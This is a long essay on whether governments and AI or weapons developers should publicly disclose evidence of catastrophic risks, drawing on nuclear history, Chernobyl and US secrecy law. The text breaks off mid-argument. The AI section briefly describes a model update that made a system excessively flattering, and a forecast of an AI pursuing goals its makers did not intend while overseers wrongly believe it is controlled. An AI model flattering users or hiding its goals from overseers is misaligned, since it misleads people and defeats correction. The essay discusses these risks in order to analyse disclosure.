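# Public disclosure of evidence about catastrophic technological risks by governments and developers

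## Hazard evidence, who holds it, and how it is withheld

Governments and companies that build a dangerous technology often learn how dangerous it is before anyone else. They run the tests, keep the accident logs and employ the people who can interpret both, so they also decide whom to tell. In the United States, the argument over disclosure goes back at least to the atomic bomb, whose builders hid the project from nearly every elected official, and it has returned with artificial intelligence. By early August 2026, the White House had finished a framework for testing the most capable AI models before release. A month later it had still not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies had any duty to release the test results.

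A *catastrophic hazard* is a way a technology could cause mass death or damage on a national or global scale. *Hazard evidence* is information bearing on whether such a hazard exists, how likely it is or how bad it would be. It includes estimates, test results, accidents and near misses. Reassuring results, such as a test that fails to find a feared effect, also count.

*Disclosure* means giving hazard evidence to someone outside the body that holds it, and the term is vague unless the recipient is named. *Withholding* means keeping the evidence from some audience. A company that finds a danger and keeps quiet is withholding evidence, but it is lying if it announces that no danger exists. Siscoe (2023), in *Moral Limits on State Secrets*, treats withholding and lying as separate moral questions and considers lying harder to justify.

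In a hypothetical case, a laboratory works on a dangerous pathogen, partly under a government contract. Its safety staff study the containment system and estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a release that would kill 100,000 people, which is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 expected deaths a year. In 999 years out of 1,000, the actual number is zero, so outsiders who watch the laboratory's record will probably see nothing wrong. Over thirty years at the same rate, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%.

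### Evidence of a danger and instructions for producing it

The figure of 1 in 1,000 matters a great deal to the people who live near the laboratory but is almost useless to someone who wants to cause a release. The study's appendices could help that person if they describe which filter fails or how the staff grow the pathogen. Most proposals for partial openness depend on separating risk estimates from technical details of this kind.

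The history of nuclear secrecy suggests that knowledge of what a weapon would do can be separated from knowledge of how to build it, though not cleanly. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of the subject, draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing-that (facts, theories, even drawings) and knowing-how (the practical skill of making and operating things, much of which nobody can write down). On that view, even a complete set of drawings is not enough to build a bomb, and a bare estimate of the bomb's effects is far less help.

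Even evidence without instructions can help a rival. According to Shapin, the biggest atomic secret was that such a weapon was possible, and the destruction of Hiroshima revealed that to everyone. An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Estimates usually carry less of this risk than instructions do, but they still carry some.

### The audiences

Six audiences matter, and they can do different things with the evidence. The public can vote, protest or move house. A legislature can pass laws and cut budgets. Regulators can inspect a site and, where the law lets them, shut it. Independent experts can check whether the hazard estimate is sound. Affected parties, meaning the people or organisations the hazard would hit first, can protect themselves. Rivals, including competing firms, hostile states and would-be attackers, might copy the technology or exploit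 its weaknesses.

A holder of evidence can easily withhold it from people who should have it. As the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, neared success, its director counted seven members of Congress who had official knowledge of it. Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president. Shapin writes that Stalin probably knew already, through the spy Klaus Fuchs.

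### Five ways of withholding

A holder can *classify* the evidence. Once an official marks the laboratory's study as secret, only people with clearance and a reason to see it may read it. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, with results going to developers and researchers "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that classification keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She adds that participating companies will presumably learn their own scores, but their uncleared engineers may not, and many of the security staff who defend critical infrastructure will not.

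Evidence can also go unpublished when no rule forbids its release. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the executive order into effect. The center continued testing for internal purposes. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times that relies on unnamed sources.

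*Delay* is milder and may have a good reason, such as repairing the filter before disclosing how it fails. But if the laboratory waits five years and changes nothing in the meantime, its neighbours face a roughly 0.5% chance of a release, or 500 expected deaths, before they hear of the danger.

The laboratory might instead be *vague*, and mention a "low residual risk of release" in its annual report. That phrase could describe a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, which with 100,000 lives at stake means 100 or 0.1 expected deaths a year. Vagueness is easy to confuse with *limited disclosure*, in which the holder tells the public that a hazard exists and gives the details to regulators or vetted experts. Under limited disclosure, someone outside the laboratory can check the number.

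Finally, the managers may *never investigate* because they decline to pay for the study. The danger is the same, but there is no figure for anyone to demand or for the firm to report, which gives the firm an incentive not to investigate.

The table follows the invented case through all five, on the assumption that nobody leaks.

| Audience | Classify | Leave unpublished | Delay five years | Make vague | Never investigate |
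|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Nothing, perhaps not even that a study exists | Nothing, unless a records request succeeds | The figure, five years late | That the risk is "low" | Nothing |
| Legislature | The figure, if officials brief members | Nothing, unless it asks | The figure late, unless it asks sooner | "Low", unless it demands the number | That no study exists, if it asks |
| Regulator | The figure, if its staff have clearance and a need to know | Whatever the laboratory must or chooses to report | The figure late, unless reporting rules apply | "Low", unless it demands the number | Nothing, unless it orders or runs a study |
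| Independent experts | Nothing, unless officials clear and consult them | Nothing; they can only estimate from outside | Figure and method, five years late | Too little to check | Only their own outside estimates |
| Affected parties (neighbours) | Nothing | Nothing | The figure, after five years of exposure | "Low", with no basis for deciding whether to move | Nothing |
| Rivals | Nothing, barring espionage | Nothing, barring espionage | The figure, five years late | That a release is possible | Nothing from the laboratory |

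Independent experts do badly in every column, which matters to the laboratory as well as to them. The 1 in 1,000 figure is one team's estimate and may be ten times too high or too low. As long as outsiders cannot see the method, the laboratory's managers are relying on a number that only their own staff have examined.

### The legal tools of secrecy

In the United States, officials classify information under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 (Information Security Oversight Office, *Classified National Security Information*, 2009). An official may classify information only if the official has the proper authority; the government owns, produces or controls the information, or had it produced; the subject falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of installations; and the official can identify or describe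 the damage to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is labeled Confidential if the expected harm is "damage," Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage." Classification usually lasts up to ten years, and officials can extend it to 25, with exceptions for human sources and key weapon designs. Officials may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. In cases of significant doubt they should leave the information unclassified, though nobody can enforce that rule in court. The laboratory's study could qualify for classification because the government paid for the work, but a purely private study outside government control could not.

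Nuclear information falls under a stricter regime. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information, according to a chapter on the Act hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Department of Energy now defines the law's "Restricted Data" as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has removed from the category. No official has to decide that a particular document is dangerous. Shapin recounts how this knowledge came to be known as "born secret", regardless of who produced it or where.

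The U.S. Freedom of Information Act, by contrast, favours disclosure. Any person may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency has 20 working days to decide, with extensions in unusual circumstances. It may refuse under nine exemptions, three of which bear on hazard evidence. These cover properly classified material; trade secrets and confidential commercial information supplied by an outside party; and internal memoranda, an exemption that can protect a draft risk assessment for 25 years. The agency may withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects or if the law prohibits release, and it must release whatever parts it can separate out. If the requester sues, a judge decides the matter afresh, and the agency bears the burden of proof. The exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress. The Act applies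 only to the executive branch, so a neighbour of the laboratory could obtain, at best, the copy that the government holds.

The AI testing framework has become a test case for these rules. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued to enforce a request for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon produced 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) thought revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

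Companies may be able to withhold some hazard evidence as trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for the chapter on trade secrets extends the term to nearly any business, scientific or technical information, provided that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and that it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it. Facts that an employee learns at work can qualify, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a text for federal juries in the western states. The design of the laboratory's filter easily fits this definition. The 1 in 1,000 estimate fits less well, because the laboratory hides it mostly to avoid alarm and lawsuits, and it is hard to name a competitor who could make money from it. A company might still claim the whole study as a secret and leave others to contest the claim. The protection has a large gap,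 because the law allows others to work out the same information independently. An outside expert who reached the same estimate unaided could therefore publish it.

Confidentiality agreements require employees, contractors and outside testers to keep what they learn secret. If the material is a trade secret, the agreement creates a duty of secrecy, and under the U.S. Code definitions a person who knowingly breaches that duty by disclosing the secret without consent has misappropriated it. An agreement can also cover material that is not a trade secret, within the limits set by whistleblower laws. Governments accept such terms too. Under the June 2026 order, the federal government gets early access to the most capable AI models subject to "nondisclosure requirements", so its testers may owe a duty of secrecy to the company whose model they are testing.

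### Four positions

People who have thought about the laboratory's choice, or real ones like it, tend towards one of four answers.

- Tell the public, because the people whom the hazard could kill have a claim to know about it and cannot hold anyone to account for what they cannot see.
- Keep the evidence an official secret, because a government that publishes it may arm an enemy or cause harm at home that silence would have avoided.
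- Warn the public and restrict the details, so that everyone knows of the danger and only regulators or vetted experts see the parts that could help someone bring it about.
- Leave the decision to the developer, who knows the technology best and whose customers, investors and insurers can penalise silence.

Few people hold any of these views without exceptions. In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, for example, a columnist conceded that nobody approves medicines or tests cars using secret methods, but still thought the government would want to keep what it learned about offensive cyber capabilities to itself.

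Much of the disagreement is about facts. Official secrecy is easier to defend if officials have mostly withheld evidence to keep it from enemies, and harder if they have mostly been hiding their own mistakes. The case for secrecy also depends on whether people panic, ignore the warning or take sensible precautions when they hear of a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death, and on whether an alarming announcement damages trust in an institution more than the later discovery that it kept quiet. Secrecy also affects voters' ability to choose the risks they live with. All of these answers may change when the evidence is held by a private company, which voters cannot remove and which stands to lose money by disclosing it.

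## The case for telling the public

People who want hazard evidence published usually argue either that the holder owes it to the people in danger or that nobody should rely on the holder's estimate until outsiders have checked it. Many people believe both, but the two arguments support somewhat different kinds of disclosure.

### The consent argument

1. People whom someone else exposes to a grave risk are entitled to a say in whether the exposure goes ahead and on what terms.
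2. They cannot have that say unless they know that the risk exists and roughly how large it is.
3. Sometimes only the government or company responsible for the risk has the evidence.
4. So the government or company must give the evidence to the people it exposes.

Defenders of the argument usually take "a say" in premise 1 to mean a collective say, exercised through elections, representatives and open argument. This is much weaker than the veto a patient has over surgery, since a majority can outvote someone on a risk to that person's life. But an individual veto can't be the standard here, because it would let a single unwilling neighbour close the pathogen laboratory from the earlier example. A collective say still requires premise 2, because voters cannot weigh a danger they have never heard of.

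If representatives study the evidence in private and decide for everyone else, voters have no way to judge whether they decided well. This arrangement is close to what the political scientist Robert Dahl called guardianship. People in other countries cannot vote for these representatives at all, though a release from the laboratory could kill them just as easily.

The weakest step is probably the one from premise 3 to the conclusion, because publishing the evidence might add to the danger. If publishing the laboratory's study helped a saboteur and doubled the yearly chance of a release from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, expected deaths among the neighbours would rise by 100 a year. Some neighbours would sensibly prefer not to know. A defender of consent can accept this and still insist that the neighbours should have had a say in making the rule that keeps the evidence from them.

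### The correction argument

1. People who assess a hazard make mistakes, and those who built the technology tend to excuse some of them.
2. Outsiders who can see the evidence catch some of the mistakes that insiders miss or excuse.
3. A mistake about a catastrophic hazard can kill a great many people before anyone learns from it.
4. So the holder should show the evidence to outsiders.

Suppose the laboratory's estimate contains a serious error, and each competent outsider who reads the study has a 10% chance of spotting it. Five readers working independently would catch it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5), and fifty would catch it 99.5% of the time. Real reviewers share training and blind spots, so adding more of them helps less than this.

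The argument alone does not justify publication, since fifty experts sworn to secrecy could also find the error. But with publication, nobody has to guess in advance which outsider will notice the problem, and the laboratory's managers will find it harder to ignore a criticism that everyone can read.

### Oppenheimer's attempt at candor

The fullest early attempt to act on these arguments began in April 1952, when the US State Department set up a panel of five consultants on disarmament. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during World War II, chaired the panel. The other members included Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, and Allen Dulles, then deputy director of the CIA.

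The panel finished its report in January 1953 and saw little hope of an arms agreement. It expected each country to acquire thousands of weapons. American superiority would then count for little, because the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to wreck the United States however many more the Americans built. The Energy Department's historian recounts in Breaking Energy that the panel recommended "a policy of candor toward the American people", including a straightforward statement of how many weapons existed and how fast the number was growing, but officials kept the full report secret.

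That July, Oppenheimer (1953) took the argument to the public in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*. He compared the United States and the Soviet Union to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. He wanted the government to publish what its atomic weapons were like and what they would probably do, roughly how many it had, how all this was likely to change over the next few years, and its general estimate of where the Soviet Union stood. He accepted that some important atomic secrets should stay secret, a few perhaps for good, though he did not list them. He also thought that only officials should discuss whether and how to approach the Soviet government about the problem.

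He kept to the secrecy rules himself, so his article could offer only a rough guess that the Soviet Union was about four years behind the United States, with an effort perhaps half the size of what the American one had been four years earlier. He said that he could not present the evidence.

His main argument was about consent. He thought American politics depends on open conflict of opinion and on a public confident that it knows the truth. No responsible person, he argued, will venture an opinion while believing that somebody else knows the facts and will not share them. So public opinion on atomic weapons could not exist, even though the newspapers were full of atomic stories, because readers could not tell which were true.

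Oppenheimer also blamed secrecy for two errors. A former president, plainly Truman, had publicly doubted officials' conclusions about Soviet atomic capability, as had two senior figures from the Manhattan Project. Those two gave wrong public advice because they no longer had access to the evidence. This is decent evidence that well-qualified people make mistakes without the facts. It shows less about whether, with the facts, they would have corrected the insiders, because the insiders were right in this case.

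Oppenheimer's other example was a high officer of the Air Defense Command who had said that American policy was to protect the country's striking force and not really the country itself, because protecting the country would interfere with the ability to retaliate. Oppenheimer called this a folly that could survive only where people who knew the facts had no one to discuss them with. The policy may not have been an error, since a strategist could argue that a secure striking force deters attack in the first place. But it was a choice about whose lives to protect, made without consulting the people concerned.

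He also answered the case for silence. He thought the enemy already had the basic facts or could work them out from published material, and that peace was safer if the enemy knew them. He answered the worry that Americans would fall into despair or accept preventive war by saying that a country that had not "looked this tiger in the eye" might back into it. This was more a conviction than an argument, since he had no evidence about how the public would react. His closest evidence was that every responsible group with whom he had discussed the prospects candidly had come away anxious and sombre.

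Oppenheimer wanted America's allies to have the same rough facts. Europeans knew little about the weapons intended for their defence, including how many there might be and what they would do, although he thought Europe was in greater danger than the United States. Under the consent argument, Europeans had at least as strong a claim to this information as Americans did, and they could not vote in American elections.

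### From Operation Candor to Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower and his National Security Council approved the idea in May 1953, according to the blog post *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*, and C. D. Jackson, his adviser on psychological warfare, was assigned to draft his speech. By July 22 the planners had outlined six fifteen-minute radio and television programmes on what they called the "Age of Peril", in a memorandum that the Eisenhower Foundation has put online. The White House's *Safety of the Republic* (1953), a schedule revised on September 9, spread the broadcasts over the Sundays of October and noted that the president's opening talk was "already drafted".

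Oppenheimer hoped that a public with the facts would help to decide policy, but the planners had a somewhat different aim. An August press report headed *Operation Candor* traced the campaign to Eisenhower's belief that Americans often opposed necessary programmes because they did not fully understand the facts behind them. Someone who publishes facts to win support has a reason to leave out any that would lose it, and the consent argument does not account for this.

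The plan met immediate opposition from Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's special assistant on atomic energy and soon the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and William Borden, the executive director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Both opposed any significant release of information that might help the Soviet Union. They also distrusted Oppenheimer because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and a second weapons laboratory. According to an account in Breaking Energy, they attacked his security record partly to attack Candor.

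In August the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced that his country had the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Charles Norberg, an official, suggested working the announcement into Candor, but within a comparison of the two countries' science, technology and industry, according to a memorandum of August 10 held by the Eisenhower Foundation. Such a programme would probably have reassured listeners more than the panel's forecast did.

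Jackson could not write a speech that Eisenhower would give. His early drafts described an atomic attack on the United States and the American retaliation so vividly that his colleagues nicknamed them "Bang! Bang!", and Eisenhower thought they would frighten people without giving them hope. In September the president suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union each give some fissile material to an international pool for peaceful use. This proposal became the focus of the speech. The administration dropped the broadcasts, and on December 8, 1953, Eisenhower delivered his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations General Assembly.

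He did disclose some things. Set against Oppenheimer's list, though, the speech was thin.

| What Oppenheimer wanted published | What Eisenhower told the United Nations |
|---|---|
| The weapons' characteristics and probable effects | Atomic bombs were more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and hydrogen weapons equalled millions of tons of TNT |
| Rough numbers | No count, only that the stockpile exceeded many times over the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War |
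| Likely changes over the next few years | The stockpile was growing daily |
| A general estimate of the Soviet position | The Soviet Union had exploded a series of devices, at least one of them involving thermonuclear reactions |

A listener learned that the danger was enormous but didn't learn enough to argue with the policy. Oppenheimer had written that the twenty-thousandth American bomb would do little to offset the two-thousandth Soviet one. To make that argument in a budget debate, a citizen would need to know whether the country had 1,000 bombs or 20,000.

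In November 1953 Borden wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Borden offered no solid evidence, but the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December and revoked it the following June. Twelve days before the revocation, Strauss had the unclassified transcript of the closed hearing published, because he had learned from FBI wiretaps that Oppenheimer's side might release favourable excerpts. A journalist remarked that "the Oppenheimer transcript is Operation Candor" because it contained so much formerly secret history.

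Officials still worried about the public's reaction. A few years later, in a Top Secret report held in the State Department files, another advisory panel urged more public knowledge of nuclear dangers and suggested systematically testing its own judgments as any programme went ahead. In January 1957 the National Security Council's Planning Board replied that a public information campaign might produce apathy or hysteria, and that foreigners might think the United States was preparing its people for war. The government's civil defence chief was asked to consider these objections and disagreed. He thought that fear grew fastest around things people half understood, and that knowing about fallout could save lives.

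### Would the secrecy survive being stated openly?

Strauss and Oppenheimer agreed that some atomic facts should stay secret, but they lacked a way to decide which secrets a democracy could accept. Philosophers have offered one, the *publicity principle*, which holds that a public policy is illegitimate if it would fail if openly stated. Immanuel Kant gave the classic version in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He reasoned that if officials must hide the principle they act on because everyone would resist it, the resistance comes from the injustice of the principle.

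Under Kant's publicity test, a policy is unjust if announcing it would defeat its purpose. The managers of a pathogen laboratory could tell neighbours that they were withholding an appendix because a saboteur could use it, and most neighbours would accept that. But if the managers said they were withholding the risk estimate because neighbours would force the laboratory to close, they would defeat their own purpose. Kant noted that passing the test does not prove a policy just, because a ruler with enough power has no need to hide anything.

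John Rawls, the American political philosopher, set a related condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Everyone must be able to know and accept the principles that govern a society's basic institutions, and to know that others accept them. In later work he extended this condition to the general beliefs that support those principles. Rawls was writing about the foundations of a political order, so it would be a stretch to derive from his work a duty to publish any particular accident report. But his condition does exclude governing by a principle, such as "keep voters calm about the bomb", that works only while voters don't know about the principle.

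Sissela Bok's work is closer to practice. In *Secrets* (1983) she defined secrecy as intentional concealment and held that, unlike lies, many secrets, such as a person's diary, need no special excuse. For governments she argued for a presumption against secrecy, because secrecy combined with power is so easy to abuse. In a version of the correction argument, she also thought that secrecy damages the judgment of the people who keep the secret, since it shuts out criticism and leaves their mistaken beliefs unexamined.

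In *Lying* (1978), Bok had allowed that a democracy may use a deceptive practice if citizens can debate it openly and agree to it in advance. Her example was the unmarked police car. Drivers can know about the policy and approve of it without knowing which cars belong to the police.

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, developed a similar idea in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). He argued that democratic accountability requires publicity, yet some policies that citizens would approve of work only in secret. He concluded that officials may keep a policy or a fact secret if citizens and their representatives can deliberate in public about the rule for keeping it secret. The secrecy can also be partial, with only the details hidden, or temporary, so that citizens can judge the policy later.

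This works well for the laboratory's appendix. Everyone can know that the appendix exists, that it describes how a filter fails, and who may read it. Neighbours who dislike the rule can campaign to change it.

Asking citizens to debate and approve rules for secrecy works less well when the secret is that the hazard exists at all. Legal scholars call a secret *deep* when outsiders do not know that there is something to ask about. A rule specific enough to debate would often reveal a deep secret. If the US government had proposed in 1942 to conceal work on an atomic bomb, it would have told Germany most of what mattered. A vaguer rule, such as "the government may conceal grave dangers when security requires it", would not reveal the secret, but citizens would not know what they were approving.

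The best fix is probably a rule that applies whether or not there is anything to hide. For example, every high-containment laboratory could be required to send its risk estimate to an independent board each year, and the board could delay publication for up to two years if it found that publication would help an attacker. Announcing the rule would reveal nothing about any particular laboratory. Citizens could debate the length of the delay, who sits on the board, and how much undisclosed risk they would tolerate. A limit on that risk seems essential. At 100 expected deaths a year, a two-year delay would mean 200 expected deaths if nobody fixed anything in the meantime, and it is hard to see why the neighbours would agree to that unless the threat from attackers was larger.

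Even this rule has two gaps. It covers only the kinds of hazard that its authors anticipated, and a new technology may fit none of them. It also relies on officials answering for their decision later, which does little for people the catastrophe has already killed. Oppenheimer's complaint applies here too. People who know that a board holds secret estimates may decide that they are not qualified to have an opinion, so even a properly authorised secret can silence debate. Thompson's answer therefore supports withholding technical details and delaying disclosure briefly, but it gives much less support to concealing a hazard's existence for years.

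### What the operators at Chernobyl did not know

The best-known example supporting the correction argument is the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986. Its design, the RBMK, had two relevant faults. First, when more of the cooling water turned to steam, the water absorbed fewer neutrons, which left more to sustain the chain reaction and raised the power further. Other effects normally outweighed this one, but not when the operators had pulled nearly all the control rods out of the core. Second, inserting the rods from that position increased the reaction for a few seconds before reducing it, so an emergency shutdown could briefly raise the power.

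Soviet specialists had seen both problems before. *Chernobyl*, a paper by the physicists Shlyakhter and Wilson, lists a partial meltdown at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and an accident at Chernobyl's own Unit 1 in 1982. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the effect of inserting the control rods, but nobody changed the operating procedures. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, testified that he had not known about the earlier accidents at reactors of the same type. On the night of the explosion, his crew was running a test with seven control rods in the core, when the required minimum was 25.

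The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers reached much the same view in INSAG-7, their 1992 report on the Chernobyl disaster. They found that after Leningrad and the 1982 accident, the Soviet authorities had made at most very limited changes to the design and to operating practice, and that the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had gone wrong at Leningrad. After the Ignalina tests, the design organisation wrote to other RBMK plants and promised modifications, but it never made them, and the procedural limits it recommended were not included in the plants' instructions. Specialists widely assumed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, but the operators at Chernobyl created them almost exactly.

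INSAG-7 corrected an earlier account by the same advisers. In 1986 they had put most of the blame on the operators, relying largely on what the Soviet delegation told a meeting in Vienna. Valerii Legasov, who led the delegation, later told the Soviet Academy of Sciences, "I did not lie in Vienna; but I did not tell the whole truth." Outside review is worth little if whoever holds the evidence chooses what the reviewers see. The advisers were independent and well qualified, but they got the main cause wrong while they lacked the design evidence.

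Shlyakhter and Wilson overstate their case when they call the Chernobyl accident the "inevitable outcome" of bad design, bad management and bad communication, since they also say that an accident of this kind rarely has a single cause and that more than one change can prevent it. Insiders found the faults but excused them, and no one had both the knowledge and the power to insist on repairs. A strong regulator or better-informed operators might have been enough to prevent the accident, even if the Soviet public had been told nothing.

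Warnings in open societies can also fail to reach the people who need them. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, which led the operators to misread the reactor's condition. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to alert other plants, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar sequence led to a partial meltdown eighteen months later. Official secrecy did not cause this failure. In the Soviet case, secrecy also shut out the journalists, foreign engineers and worried neighbours who might have made up for the failure of formal channels.

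### The position applied to AI

In 2025 writers on AI began to use both arguments against the companies that train the most capable models. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in Transformer, criticized Google for releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing anything about its safety tests, and OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 with no safety document at all. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The article also cited an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI's testing failed to catch the problem, and outside experts might have caught it, though nobody tested whether they would have.

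The AI governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball make the consent argument there too. They say that deliberate regulation is impossible while the public and even many experts have no idea what companies are building.

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) makes the fullest case for telling the public. Kokotajlo defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before telling the public about it. He expected this gap to grow as systems became able to automate a company's own research, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. He predicted that they would bring in the White House, partly so that the president would regard any whistleblower as a traitor.

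A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a system with goals its makers did not intend, which the people in charge wrongly believed was under control. If the people in charge were right, a tiny group would hold unprecedented power over everyone else. He says he is not confident in these forecasts. The secrecy he forecast has a partial parallel in the June 2026 instruction that stopped a US government unit from publishing its AI assessments, although that instruction concerned test results, not the existence of a model.

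He opposes publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, because terrorists could get them. But he would have companies post the scores of their best internal systems once those pass a set threshold, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models, and publish a "safety case" explaining why they think the public is not in danger. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower on the problem, though he doesn't show how he got the figure.

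Kokotajlo used to think that openness would speed up a race that the least careful developer would win. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spying and hacking, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. His case depends heavily on those two judgments. If a hesitant rival would spend another $50 billion after seeing a published score, or would learn from it that some approach works, then disclosure does harm that he mostly assumes won't occur.

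One commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that telling people about a system does not give them control over it, and that no existing institution can reliably turn humanity's wishes into instructions for an AI. This is a fair challenge to the consent argument, which requires someone who can act on the evidence once it is public. Congress could act in the case of the bomb, and Oppenheimer pointed out that the weapons programme would not have grown if Congress had refused the money. A company that pays for its own training runs does not need money from Congress. Kokotajlo concedes that under his proposals the same small group would still make the decisions, though far more people would be in a position to tell them they are wrong.

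## The case for official secrecy

Defenders of official secrecy generally accept that a government should usually warn its citizens. They think catastrophic hazards are an exception, because publishing the evidence could help an enemy, frighten people into harming themselves, mislead anyone who sees only the worst figure, or give a hard decision to people who aren't equipped to make it. Some also argue that experts assess a danger more honestly when the public can't read the result.

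### Telling an enemy

When a government publishes information for its citizens, other countries can read it too. Strauss opposed Operation Candor largely for this reason, and the race to build the atomic bomb offers some evidence for his view. Early in the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish his results on graphite, which slows neutrons and so helps a reactor to run. German scientists had measured graphite badly and ruled it out, and Fermi's paper might have corrected their mistake. They never discovered it, as Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), and depended instead on a single supply of heavy water, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

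Small slips can matter too. In August 1945 the US government published an official history of the bomb project, known as the Smyth Report. The first edition had a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products absorb neutrons and suppress the reaction. Officials cut it from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two texts, and the deletion showed them that the problem was important.

The best reply to the case for secrecy is that a determined enemy often has the evidence already. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages on the atomic bomb. *Who needs to know*, in the London Review of Books, describes a classified lecture that Klaus Fuchs attended, the contents of which he passed to the Soviet Union. Classification was mostly keeping the lecture from Americans by the time the Russians had put it on the web, but the US government still kept it classified.

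Some hazards threaten a country's enemies as well as the country itself. During the Second World War, American physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Ord points out that a secret German programme could have caused this disaster as easily as an American one. If the danger had been real, the United States would have had a strong reason to warn German physicists, although doing so would have revealed the American project.

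### Causing harm through fear

Suppose the pathogen laboratory from the earlier example announces its risk estimate, and all 100,000 neighbours flee for a week. At 100 expected deaths a year, a week away saves about two lives. If road crashes and interrupted medical care kill one in every 10,000 people who leave, leaving kills ten, and the announcement causes about eight more deaths than silence would have.

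Fear could cause more deaths if it closed the laboratory permanently. If the vaccines developed there save 500 lives a year, closing it would avoid 100 expected deaths and cause 500. American officials in the 1960s had a similar worry about nuclear power when they suppressed a study of reactor accidents.

This argument depends on predicting how people will behave, and officials often make that prediction without consulting the research on panic. It also compares silence with a badly handled announcement, when the laboratory could publish the risk along with advice and help people who want to move. Over thirty years of silence, the neighbours would face 3,000 expected deaths, many of which an orderly move could have prevented. The net 400 lives a year that the vaccines save are a good argument for keeping the laboratory open, and its managers could make that argument in public.

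Secrecy can also make the eventual public reaction worse. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate, worried that a planned underwater bomb test might ignite the sea. He was more afraid of the backlash if the public later learned that scientists had accepted such a risk on flimsy grounds. He thought that backlash might end scientific freedom.

### Worst cases without their probabilities

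In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a black hole. While trying to calm them, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned another possibility, the *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his comments still brought a surge of media inquiries.

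One explanation from the time, quoted in the same article, listed four conditions that would all have to hold before "there just might be a problem". Strangelets would have to exist, form fairly stable lumps, carry a negative charge, and be something that RHIC could make. If each condition had a 1 in 100 chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 1 in 100 million. A newspaper that quoted the conclusion without the conditions would leave readers thinking that physicists had built a doomsday machine.

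The obvious remedy is to publish the probability alongside the worst case. If officials withhold both, someone may leak only the worst case. The worst case matters even when its probability is tiny. In 1999, when 6 billion people were alive, a 1 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounted to 60 expected deaths, not counting future generations. When nobody can estimate the probability, the public should be told that too, because it is part of the evidence.

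### Guardianship

Dahl's *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) examines *guardianship*, the view that such decisions should be left to the competent. Dahl traces this view to Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule. The argument for it runs roughly as follows.

1. Only people who are competent to make a decision should make it.
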